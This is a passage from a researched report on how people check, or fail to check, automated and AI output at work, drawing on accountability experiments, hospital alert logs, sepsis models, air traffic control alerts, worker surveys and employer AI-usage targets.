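The result on accuracy is weaker than HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* suggests when it calls the results "clear and striking". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's tables that the recruiters made the right decision 75.4% of the time with the weaker tool, 74.4% with the better one and 72.3% without AI. The gap between the two tools was statistically significant only on a measure that also took the recruiters' confidence into account, and even then only barely. The recruiters were also told that the better tool had been performing "very well" and made "a few"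 mistakes, while the other had been performing "well" and made "some", so the wording may have affected them as much as the percentages they were given. Collins considers the findings on time and effort more likely to hold up.

He also points out that recruiters with the 85% tool would have done better by accepting every recommendation, because using their own judgement made their results more than 10 percentage points worse. He concludes that people should not be doing simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right when the person has no better information than the AI, as in this task, where an application gives only indirect evidence of someone's mathematical ability. His conclusion is less convincing for the claims handler, who can look up the deadline.

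A bonus for accuracy encourages staff to work harder, but that doesn't always make them more accurate. If a claims handler responds by checking the policy, both she and the insurer gain. A recruiter who works harder may only find more reasons to overrule a tool that performs better than she does.

### Being accountable to someone

Much of the research on accountability and automation comes from flight simulator studies in the 1990s. Researchers in this field count omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows an automated instruction that is wrong. Sending an AI draft with the wrong deadline is closer to a commission error.

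According to Marcoccia and colleagues, an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 showed that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced both overreliance and the commission errors that follow from it. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result from a simulated combat task, in which 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid misidentified more targets, but not if they had been made accountable. Accountability therefore seems to have helped more when the aid was wrong more often, at least in this task.

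In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots trained on computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and strategies checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also found less automation bias among people who felt accountable.

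The researchers compared the pilots' feelings of accountability only afterwards, so the results do not establish that employers should cultivate such feelings instead of imposing accountability. A conscientious pilot would probably both feel accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots may also feel responsible enough already that an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, telling staff that they are accountable should have the most effect on those who have never been asked about their decisions.

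Accountability can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers' use of research, accountable participants generally paid closer attention to the evidence and relied more on their own judgement when the evidence was poor. One group, the creatives, gave the research less weight when they were accountable. Accountable participants also became more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. A manager who judges care by how confidently someone defends a decision could therefore easily be misled.

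### Whether a second person helps

Employers often respond to a serious error by requiring a second person to approve the work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a similar requirement in another experiment. *Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports the experiment, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it more fully.

In this experiment, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. The pilot steered and pressed the buttons. In the pairs, a co-pilot also watched for events that required action while working through multiplication problems. An automated aid told them when to act, but it gave six wrong instructions and missed six events. The students knew that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

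On average, they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count. If two people each followed wrong instructions about 54% of the time, independently, both would follow the same one only 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54), or fewer than two times in six. An experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit from a second person, but probably not one that large.

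The two were clearly not checking independently. They saw the same instruction at the same moment, the co-pilot had calculations to do, and both were responsible for monitoring, so each could assume that the other had looked. In a separate experiment, Skitka found that students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors. People may also shift that responsibility to a colleague.

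The crew experiment also tested a warning and a rule. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, which made no detectable difference. A third of the students learned in training that they must verify every instruction. On average, they followed 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students did better when they also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what errors result and how to prevent them. They followed 2.59 wrong instructions, but missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

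The rule's failure is surprising because checking took only a glance at another part of the screen. But the rule was only an instruction, and the report does not mention anyone asking the students afterwards whether they had followed it. An office policy requiring staff to verify all AI output may have just as little effect if nobody asks them how they confirmed a particular fact.

The participants were students using a simple aid decades ago, and a reviewer with no other task might well do better. Still, an insurer that sends each draft to a second handler should not count on catching most of the errors that get past the first. The second check would be more independent if the reviewer looked up the deadline before seeing the draft, although that would take longer and the crew experiment did not test it.

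### Answering for results or for methods

These experiments held participants accountable for outcomes by paying them for being right, however they reached their answers. In their review, Lerner and Tetlock favoured asking people how they reached a decision instead, but none of these experiments compared the two approaches in people using a chatbot.

They probably work differently in an office, because a supervisor can detect a lack of checking more easily than the errors it causes. Suppose the handler never checks anything, so 50 of her 1,000 replies contain an error. A supervisor who examines 20 replies at random for mistakes would expect to find one, and would find none about 36% of the time. If he asked how she confirmed the facts in the same 20 replies, he would learn that she hadn't confirmed any. Judging her by complaints would be even less informative than looking for mistakes.

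Outcome accountability can also punish the wrong person. A handler who checks the policy but misreads a badly worded clause may receive a complaint, while a colleague who checks nothing may not. Staff who see this could reasonably conclude that complaints are mostly luck. The payments avoided this problem because the researchers knew the correct answers and marked every response.

When supervisors ask about methods, staff may learn to produce the evidence and skip the thinking. If the supervisor counts how often the handler opened the policy, she can open it without reading it. A question such as "Which clause gives the deadline?" is harder to answer without reading the policy, and her answer also shows him whether she found the right clause. But the supervisor has to know the policy and spend time on the answers, so this takes more work than a rule or a warning.

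### What 20 cents can show about a job

Small payments can reduce carelessness with AI. People rejected more wrong advice when a few cents were at stake than when nothing was, and in the maze experiments they rejected more when the bonus was larger. Lack of ability alone would not explain this.

Larger payments would not necessarily solve the problem. The Boston consultants had annual bonuses at stake, and many still made mistakes with GPT-4. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn about half an hour's extra pay for accuracy, yet those with the better tool put in less effort. Money helps when people suspect an error and have a way to find it, but it helps much less when they feel 75% sure of a made-up answer.

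A salary also differs from these payments because it stays the same whether or not the handler checks today's drafts. A bonus for accurate replies would be closer, but the handler might have to weigh it against a target for replies sent. The experiments offered no reward for speed, so their results are probably a fair guide to what happens when only accuracy is rewarded, which is rare at work.

Threats of discipline are even further from anything tested. Losing 10 cents is certain, immediate and private, while a formal warning is unlikely, delayed and potentially serious. The threat of a warning might make the handler check more, but it might also lead her to refer every decision upwards or keep quiet about an error she discovers after the email has gone. Neither Marcoccia's participants nor Shaw and Nave's had a manager to hide a mistake from.

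## What logs of deployed systems show about alert fatigue

The experiments on warnings were short, but hospitals have years of data because their prescribing software stores each order, any alert the order triggered and what the doctor did next. Researchers have analysed logs from as early as 2001, and these logs are probably the longest record of people responding to computer warnings at work.

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles and found that most allergy-checking systems apply rules from a database. These rule-based systems are not AI. A basic one raises an alert if the patient's allergy list includes the drug or a related one.

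These alerts are also about a decision the doctor made herself. If she dismisses one, she is trusting her own judgement over the software's, whereas a claims handler who ignores a flag on an assistant's draft is trusting the assistant. The logs are therefore better evidence of how people cope with frequent warnings than of how readily they believe a machine.

### Twenty years of dismissed alerts

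*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a range of 49% to 96% for the share of alerts that doctors override, meaning that they go ahead with an order despite the alert. Poly and colleagues later found a similar range.

Override rates have risen at some hospitals. Légat and colleagues describe a study by Topaz and colleagues of two academic medical centres, where doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The share of alerts they heeded therefore fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. In another study, by Lin and colleagues, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, although those figures come from only 105 and 420 alerts.

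Doctors may have grown tired of the alerts, but the alerts may also have become less useful. Allergy lists often include ordinary side effects and allergies that patients don't have. In one study that Légat and colleagues cite, 55 patients who had tested negative for penicillin allergy returned within a year, and 20 of them left with the allergy back on their record without good reason. Many systems also warn about whole classes of related drugs. If these problems got worse between 2004 and 2013, doctors would have been right to dismiss more alerts.

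*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports the most extreme recent figure. Staff at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9% of the hospital's 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. Patients who had any alerts had an average of 11 each.

### Too many alerts, or the same ones for too long

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians treating complicated patients receive more alerts than they can sort through, many of them uninformative. The second is desensitisation, in which clinicians notice an alert when it is new but gradually stop responding as they get used to it. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts if the problem is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

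The data came from 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders, for instance to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. The reminders are more informative about alert fatigue, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts and that rate had almost no room to fall.

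Ancker and colleagues could not feasibly read more than a million alerts to judge which were useful, so they counted repeats, which are alerts that the same clinician received about the same patient more than once in a year. They chose repeats because earlier research suggested that these carry little new information. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats. The table splits clinicians at the median on each measure and shows the share of reminders each group accepted.

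| | Clinicians above the median | Clinicians below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Number of conditions per patient | 18.9% | 23.5% |
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |

After adjustment for other factors, clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept a reminder (95% CI 18% to 40%). Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of acceptance (5% to 14%). These changes are relative, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit, or 18% with a repeat share five points higher.

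Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders from the month of their launch. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. Many of the patients who came in later that season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

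The data therefore support overload over desensitisation, but the size of the overload effect is uncertain, partly because ignoring a reminder may cause repeats. If a clinician doesn't order the vaccine, the reminder is likely to come back the next time she opens the patient's record, so clinicians who accept fewer reminders would receive more repeats even if the repeats had no effect on them.

The effect of extra reminders may also reflect how much a clinician can do in one visit. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If she had time to act on only a fixed number, an increase to 4.2 would cut the share she accepted by 24%, which is most of the 30% fall. She could be reading every reminder carefully and putting some off until the next visit. In that case, a hospital that wants patients vaccinated might need longer visits or help from a nurse, rather than fewer reminders.

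Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload, but they measured it by the number of patients and visits a year, and a clinician with twice as many visits may work twice as many days. They had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so employers can't conclude from this study that busy staff check as much as anyone else.

The study also does not rule out desensitisation. It included only six new reminders, and the clinicians already received thousands of others, so they may have been tired of reminders before the study began. Other logs do show a decline. In a study by Embi and Leonard, cited by Ancker and colleagues, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

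In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) analysed 2.7 million alerts that 993 doctors at the Seoul hospital group mentioned earlier received in the first 18 months of a new system. Overrides began trending upwards after about a year, and doctors' override rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. However, the alert rate apparently rose at around the same time, and doctors who received more alerts had larger increases in overrides. Overload could therefore explain the increase just as well as desensitisation.

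Both explanations could apply to AI tools. An assistant that flags the same sentence each time a claims handler revises a letter is in effect repeating a reminder, which a supplier can easily fix. Desensitisation seems more likely with a standing disclaimer, which never changes or requires a response. Hospital logs can't test this because prescribing software records only alerts about particular orders.

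### How often the doctor was right

Poly and colleagues collected studies in which reviewers judged whether doctors had good reason to override an alert. The reviewers, mostly pharmacists and doctors, checked patients' records against guidelines. They accepted reasons such as a patient having already taken the drug without trouble. The table gives the lowest and highest results from individual studies.

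| Subject of the alert | Studies | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 7 | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 2 | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 3 | 44% to 89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 8 | 0% to 84% |
| Kidney function | 4 | 12% to 88% |
| Older patients | 2 | 14% to 57% |

Doctors were usually right to dismiss allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. They were right much less often when they dismissed alerts about kidney function and older patients, perhaps because those alerts often call for a change of dose or drug that is easy to overlook. A hospital that judged its doctors by their overall override rate would miss this difference, and an insurer that combined flags about tone with flags about deadlines would miss a similar one.

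Some of the spread probably comes from the reviewers rather than the doctors. The three drug-interaction results from intensive care units are 0%, 82% and 84%. Doctors in similar units are unlikely to differ that much, so the studies probably selected different alerts or applied different standards.

As in the Seoul emergency department, a doctor could correctly dismiss most irrelevant alerts without reading them. Comparing alerts that deserve different amounts of attention may show whether doctors thought about them, and the Alabama data allow this comparison. In 70% of the alerts there, the patient had already received the drug, often after someone had recorded the allergy. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs.

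Staff overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of it. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, compared with 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. These differences are tiny for staff who are supposed to weigh the risk. Masud and colleagues suggest that staff may override most interruptive alerts automatically. Nearly all the alerts, including those about severe reactions, may also have been irrelevant, because most concerned a related drug. Nobody reviewed the individual cases, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

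An employer could make the same comparison with an AI tool's flags. If the claims handler dismisses flags on deadlines as often as flags on greetings, either the deadline flags are as useless as the others or she isn't reading them. Someone would need to check a sample of the deadlines to find out which.

Most dismissals do no harm, but inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. All five studies of drug harm in a review by Poly and colleagues linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. Légat and colleagues found only one study of what happened to patients after doctors overrode allergy alerts, and harm was infrequent. There is also some evidence that large numbers of trivial alerts lead to mistakes about serious ones. In a study of the blood thinner warfarin that Ancker and colleagues cite, Miller and colleagues found that the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number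 of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

### Controllers who kept responding

False alarms don't always make people ignore true ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of a possible conflict between two aircraft. Of these, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. There was no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true ones or reacted more slowly.

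Wickens and colleagues found no evidence of either. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that these were true alerts. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, so they were evidently not waiting for the software to identify conflicts. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reports much the same result for 497 alerts at five facilities. The two papers appear to use largely the same data, so the second adds little independent support. A comparison of only five facilities could also miss a modest effect.

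The controllers probably kept responding because they were already watching the aircraft and could judge most alerts from what they knew. Similarly, the students in the simulated chemical plant kept responding to alarms when they could check them quickly. This explanation also fits the exception, in which controllers complied less with the alerts and relied more on the system when a conflict was hard to visualise. In Meyer's terms, that would mean they acted less on warnings and trusted silence more, which is a bad combination if the system both gives false alarms and misses conflicts.

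Their alerts were also right about half the time, whereas only 7% of the alerts in the Seoul emergency department were relevant. Other air traffic systems have done worse. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes a system in West Africa where experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. Controllers there probably responded less readily than those Wickens and colleagues studied.

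An experienced handler who knows the insurer's policies by heart is in a similar position to a controller. She can see at once that "60 days" is wrong, and a few false flags won't stop her noticing. A new handler can't judge a flag without looking up the policy, so false flags are more likely to discourage her from checking.

### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Many American hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Some of these systems use machine learning, so their logs are more relevant to current AI tools than logs from allergy checkers are.

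The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic, is one of the most widely used sepsis alert systems. According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*, it fired more than 140,000 alerts across Yale's health system in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged only 13% of them. AgileMD sells a rival tool that Yale now uses, so it has a commercial interest in how Epic's model is judged. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, also gives 13% for one major health system in 2023, probably from the same data.

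Staff had good reason to be sceptical if the model worked as poorly at Yale as it did elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Using a six-hour window around the onset of sepsis, the model's positive predictive value was 7.6%, or about 13 alerts for each real case. Half of the alerts came at or after onset. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers a newer version at four health systems and still reports a low positive predictive value and a high alert burden.

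Clinicians responded to most alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of the patient for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. Users of most other systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff.

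To find out why, Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. Few understood how the system worked, and most didn't mind. Many had started using it because a colleague or head of department recommended it. They valued sessions where they could question the developers about design choices, and they liked being able to adjust the interface and the sensitivity of the alerts. The hospital had also switched off its old sepsis alert, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting staff for the same test.

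These interviews describe what users of a successful system liked about it, and hospitals may have done similar things for systems that failed. Henry and colleagues include people who developed TREWS and have a financial interest in it. Mirugwe credits much of TREWS's success to involving clinicians in its design, but points out that the two systems also differ in their training data, what they try to predict, where hospitals used them and how much support they had.

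Staff may instead have responded more to TREWS because its alerts were more often right. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, or more than one in three. The figure for Epic's model was 7.6%. The two aren't directly comparable, because Epic's was based on records rather than a clinician's judgement at the time, but the gap is large. If staff respond to alerts according to whether checking them is worth the effort, they would respond more to TREWS even if nobody had recommended it.

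However, the organisation's efforts may have contributed to that accuracy. After feedback from clinicians and the hospital's safety team, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ trouble before alerting anyone. This gave staff less early warning, but they could check whether an alert made sense by examining the patient. A technical team working alone might not have made that choice.

Yale also raised its response rate. With the replacement tool, nurses completed a screening step for more than 90% of the patients it flagged. The health system tracked whether nurses completed the step, and this tracking may have mattered as much as the tool. *Alert to Action* describes a smaller improvement at Ochsner Health, where designers tried to make sepsis alerts easier to use and gave the team a shared checklist.

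| System | What the log counted | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's model at Yale | Staff acknowledged the alert | 13% |
| Sepsis alerts at Ochsner, in *Alert to Action* | Staff acted on the alert | 16% |
| TREWS at five hospitals | A clinician recorded an evaluation | 89% |
| The replacement tool at Yale | A nurse completed the screening step | Over 90% |

Each hospital counted a different action, and none of these actions shows that a clinician reached the right conclusion. When clinicians evaluated a TREWS alert for a patient who had sepsis by the researchers' later criteria, they confirmed it in only 71% of cases. They were also less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours, and more likely to dismiss a correct alert on evening and night shifts. Alert overload may therefore have affected how clinicians responded even to a system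 that most of them used.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study by Adams and colleagues in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. The faster response may have saved lives, but the researchers didn't randomise response times, and clinicians may have responded fastest to patients whose condition was easiest to recognise and treat.

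### Approving a coding agent's commands

Of current AI tools, coding agents probably produce logs most like a hospital's alert logs, because the user has to click before the agent continues. Anthropic reported that users approved nearly all of its own agent's requests. This resembles the response to drug-allergy alerts in Alabama and is just as hard to interpret.

Suppose a developer is asked to approve 1,000 commands in a month and should refuse the 10 that are harmful. If she reads every request and refuses those 10, her approval rate is 99%. A colleague who approves every request without reading it lets through all the harmful commands and has a rate of 100%. A firm that saw only these rates could hardly tell the two developers apart.

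If people stop reading prompts because they get too many, removing harmless and repeated ones should help. An agent's requests to run the same test after every small change are an obvious place to start. Suppose a developer gets 1,000 prompts, 10 of which she should refuse, and an automated check approves 900 of the harmless commands for her. Now 10 of the 100 prompts she sees need refusing, so she has more reason to read each one. But if the check also approves two of the harmful commands without her seeing them, the change is worthwhile only if her closer attention to the other eight prevents more harm than those two cause.

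### What a click leaves out

Staff usually don't click anything in response to a standing disclaimer. The insurer's log may show that the handler opened a draft at 10:42 and sent it at 10:44, but not whether she noticed the line about mistakes or what she did in those two minutes.

It is also hard to tell from a recorded click why a clinician overrode an alert. Once the clinicians in Ancker's study had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. They may have done so out of habit, or because they had already decided that the patient should stay on the drug and had no reason to decide again each time the alert returned.

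Asking for a reason when staff override an alert doesn't solve the problem. In Alabama, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but the log doesn't show whether anyone took precautions. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

Logged acceptances can also overstate how often clinicians act on alerts. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders, even if she then ordered nothing. TREWS logs can instead understate the response, because a doctor could see the alert and treat the patient without recording an evaluation.

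Logs are better evidence that a check did not happen than that it did. If the handler approves a flagged deadline two seconds after opening the draft and hasn't opened the policy that day, she almost certainly hasn't looked the deadline up, although she may know it by heart. If she takes five minutes, she may have been checking the policy or talking on the phone.

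## What staff and employers report about pressure and checking

A log can show that the claims handler approved a flagged deadline in two seconds, but not that she had 40 more drafts to clear before lunch. Someone has to ask her or watch her work to find that out. Researchers have done both with office workers, child-welfare staff and radiologists, and journalists have reported what employers reward. But people don't always know why they skipped a check, and they may remember being more careful than they were.

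### How often people say they check

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people in 47 countries, carried out for the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG. According to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, over 48,000 people responded between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 32,000 of them were workers. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work, about a third used it weekly or daily, and almost half admitted to using it inappropriately.

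The word "inappropriately" is too broad to show how many people skip checks. It could cover a handler who pastes a customer's medical details into a public chatbot, one who passes off a draft as her own work, and one who sends a draft unread. Only the last has ignored a warning about accuracy. Some people may not have known what their employer considered appropriate. In Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, only 40% of respondents said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and 39% had received any AI training.

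The survey also ended before Shopify and others announced the usage requirements described below, so it can't show their effect.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nearly three-quarters were under 35. Each participant described three real tasks and said whether they had thought critically while doing them. They said they had in 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%.

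That figure doesn't measure how often people verified answers either, because Lee and colleagues counted many activities as critical thinking, including setting a goal, rewording a prompt and adjusting the tone of an answer. The claims handler who sent a draft with the wrong deadline had read it for tone, so she could truthfully have reported thinking critically. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 people described comparing AI output with another source, and 23 described looking at the sources the AI had cited. Others may have made these checks without mentioning them.

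People may check less often than their answers suggest. Before answering, participants read examples of good practice, such as verifying the accuracy of code, which may have led some to remember being more careful than they were. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people reported reading the AI's sources about twice as often as they were logged opening one.

People's confidence in the AI and in themselves on a specific task predicted whether they reported critical thinking better than their overall trust in generative AI did. They rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. A 60% chance of reporting it, for example, would become about 43% with one extra point. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with odds about 30% higher. Overall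 trust in generative AI had no detectable relationship with critical thinking once the analysis allowed for these ratings.

This does not necessarily show overreliance, since people may have been most confident in the AI on the tasks it does best. The survey did not establish whether the outputs were right, so it can't distinguish sensibly accepting a corrected comma from accepting an invented deadline.

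### The reasons people give

Lee and colleagues also sorted what people wrote about why they had not thought critically, or had found it difficult.

| Obstacle | People who mentioned it, of 319 |
|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI for the task | 83 |
| They didn't know how to improve a poor answer | 72 |
| They couldn't judge the answer, for instance because they didn't know the subject | 58 |
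| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| They lacked time | 44 |
| The AI's output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
| They didn't consider it part of their job | 11 |

About one in seven people mentioned a lack of time, roughly half as many as mentioned trust. These were free-text answers, so the figures show what came to mind rather than how common each obstacle was. The obstacles can also be connected. A handler who stopped checking in a busy month and heard of no errors afterwards might now say she doesn't check because she trusts the assistant.

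One sales representative said that a daily quota, which had to be met or the job was at risk, meant using AI to save time without "much room to ponder over the result". Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this when an employer rewards output and can't see whether staff check their work. But the quota was for sales, so an employer could remove every target for AI use without reducing the pressure on this person.

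The few who thought checking was someone else's job may have been right. One wrote marketing pages with ChatGPT and left another part of the team to check them. This division of labour is efficient if those colleagues have the time and sources to check, but risky if each person can assume the other has looked, as in the simulated cockpit.

People also said why they were careful, and the most common reason, mentioned by 116 of them, was avoiding a bad outcome. A pharmacist double-checked documents about her professional development because a reviewer would read them and she feared suspension if they were wrong. She knew about the review before she started, which is one of the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helps. Only 13 people mentioned wanting to develop their own skills.

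### What employers reward

Several large companies have given staff incentives to use AI more, whether or not they use it well. The Irish Times carried a Financial Times article on these incentives in 2026, and IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* adds details about Accenture and Meta.

| Employer | What it measured | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | "Reflexive" use of AI, expected of everyone | Performance reviews |
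| Microsoft | Developers' use of AI | Appraisals |
| Accenture | Senior staff's use of its AI tools | Promotion |
| Shoosmiths, a law firm | One million Copilot prompts in a year | A £1 million bonus for the firm's staff |
| Amazon | Developers' consumption of AI | A place on an internal leader board |

At Amazon, some workers responded by automating tasks that didn't need doing. After the Financial Times reported this in May 2026, the company took the leader boards offline, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". According to the article, the company still sets usage targets for most of its developers.

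This is a clear example of Kerr's point that people produce whatever the employer counts. It is weaker evidence about ignored warnings, because a wrong result from an automated task misleads nobody if nobody needs the result. The main cost is the computing bill, and the article suggests that rising bills are one reason companies are reconsidering these incentives.

Shoosmiths' scheme probably put less pressure on individuals than a leader board, where every extra task can improve a developer's own position, because one person's prompts made almost no difference to whether the firm reached its target. Its 1,200 staff reached the target of a million prompts four months early, which would have earned each of them about £830 if they shared the bonus equally. The firm told staff to use Copilot for research and emails but not for "the practice of law". Its chief executive, David Jackson, said the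 firm cared more that staff used the technology than about what they did with it. The next bonus depends on how many accreditations staff earn in a training scheme.

A usage target would discourage checking mainly by leaving less time for it, as a target for drafts sent does. It doesn't directly reward accepting a bad answer. If the insurer counted prompts, a handler who rejected a draft and asked for two more would score higher than one who sent the first draft.

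A target for using the assistant could also increase errors without making anyone less careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that the handler uses the assistant for 1,000 routine drafts. Fifty contain an error, and she catches half, so she sends 25 letters with errors. To meet the target, she starts using it for another 200 letters on complicated claims, and one in five of those drafts contains an error. That adds 40 errors. She still catches half, but she now sends 45 letters with errors in total.

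One engineer quoted in the article said that his employer was pushing staff to adapt their problems to the tool, and that the campaign had led to errors that took a long time to repair. Another objected that a usage measure took away his choice of the best tool for a job. Both were anonymous, and neither account includes a count of errors.

After The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta's review platform would evaluate developers on their AI usage, a Meta spokesperson told IT Brew that reviews instead depended on the "impact generated by these tools". Impact is a better measure than usage because a needless task has no impact. However, a manager can usually see that a feature shipped early long before anyone finds a fault in it, so measuring impact may still give little credit for checking. Read literally, the statement also leaves unclear how Meta would judge a developer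 who achieved the same impact without AI.

The investment firm AllianceBernstein asks its asset managers how often they challenged or overrode the AI, whether they recorded the decision, and whether they turned out to be right. The last question matters most because if the firm counted only overrides, managers could meet expectations by rejecting good advice.

It is hard to tell how common AI usage requirements are, because the figures come largely from companies with something to sell. IT Brew cites a survey by AI Resume Builder, which makes CV-writing software, in which 58% of 1,295 companies required a certain number of employees to use AI. Such requirements are not necessarily tied to pay or performance reviews.

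ITPro's *Faking it* describes a survey of 1,000 American workers by Visier, which sells software for analysing a workforce. In the survey, 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders, and only 28% were convinced that their leaders fully understood how staff used AI. The second finding supports the case for buying Visier's software. Both figures may still be accurate, but before acting on them an employer should want to see the questions and know how Visier found its respondents.

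If the 48% is even roughly right, it is a problem for anyone who uses questionnaires to study targets. According to the Financial Times article, staff in the first years of ChatGPT were more likely to hide their use of AI than to boast about it. Where an employer now rewards AI use, staff have a reason to exaggerate it. A rise in reported use after a company introduces a target could therefore come partly from staff changing what they report.

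### Pressure to agree with a risk score

The closest look at how an employer's monitoring can change people's decisions comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, staff there have used a tool that uses public records to score each reported family from 1 to 20 on the risk that a child will later go into foster care. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or more, the county investigates unless the supervisor overrides the tool's recommendation.

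*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of observations and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. Staff knew that an internal analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode mandatory investigations. Nobody had told them of a limit on overrides, but they felt that they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some admitted that they sometimes agreed with the tool's score against their own best judgement. One explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

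Overriding the tool's score also took more work than accepting it. A supervisor who rejected a high score had to write an explanation, a step the tool's designers intended to prompt reflection. Staff found writing these explanations tedious and rarely heard whether anyone had read them. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right, and some staff stopped giving feedback. Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

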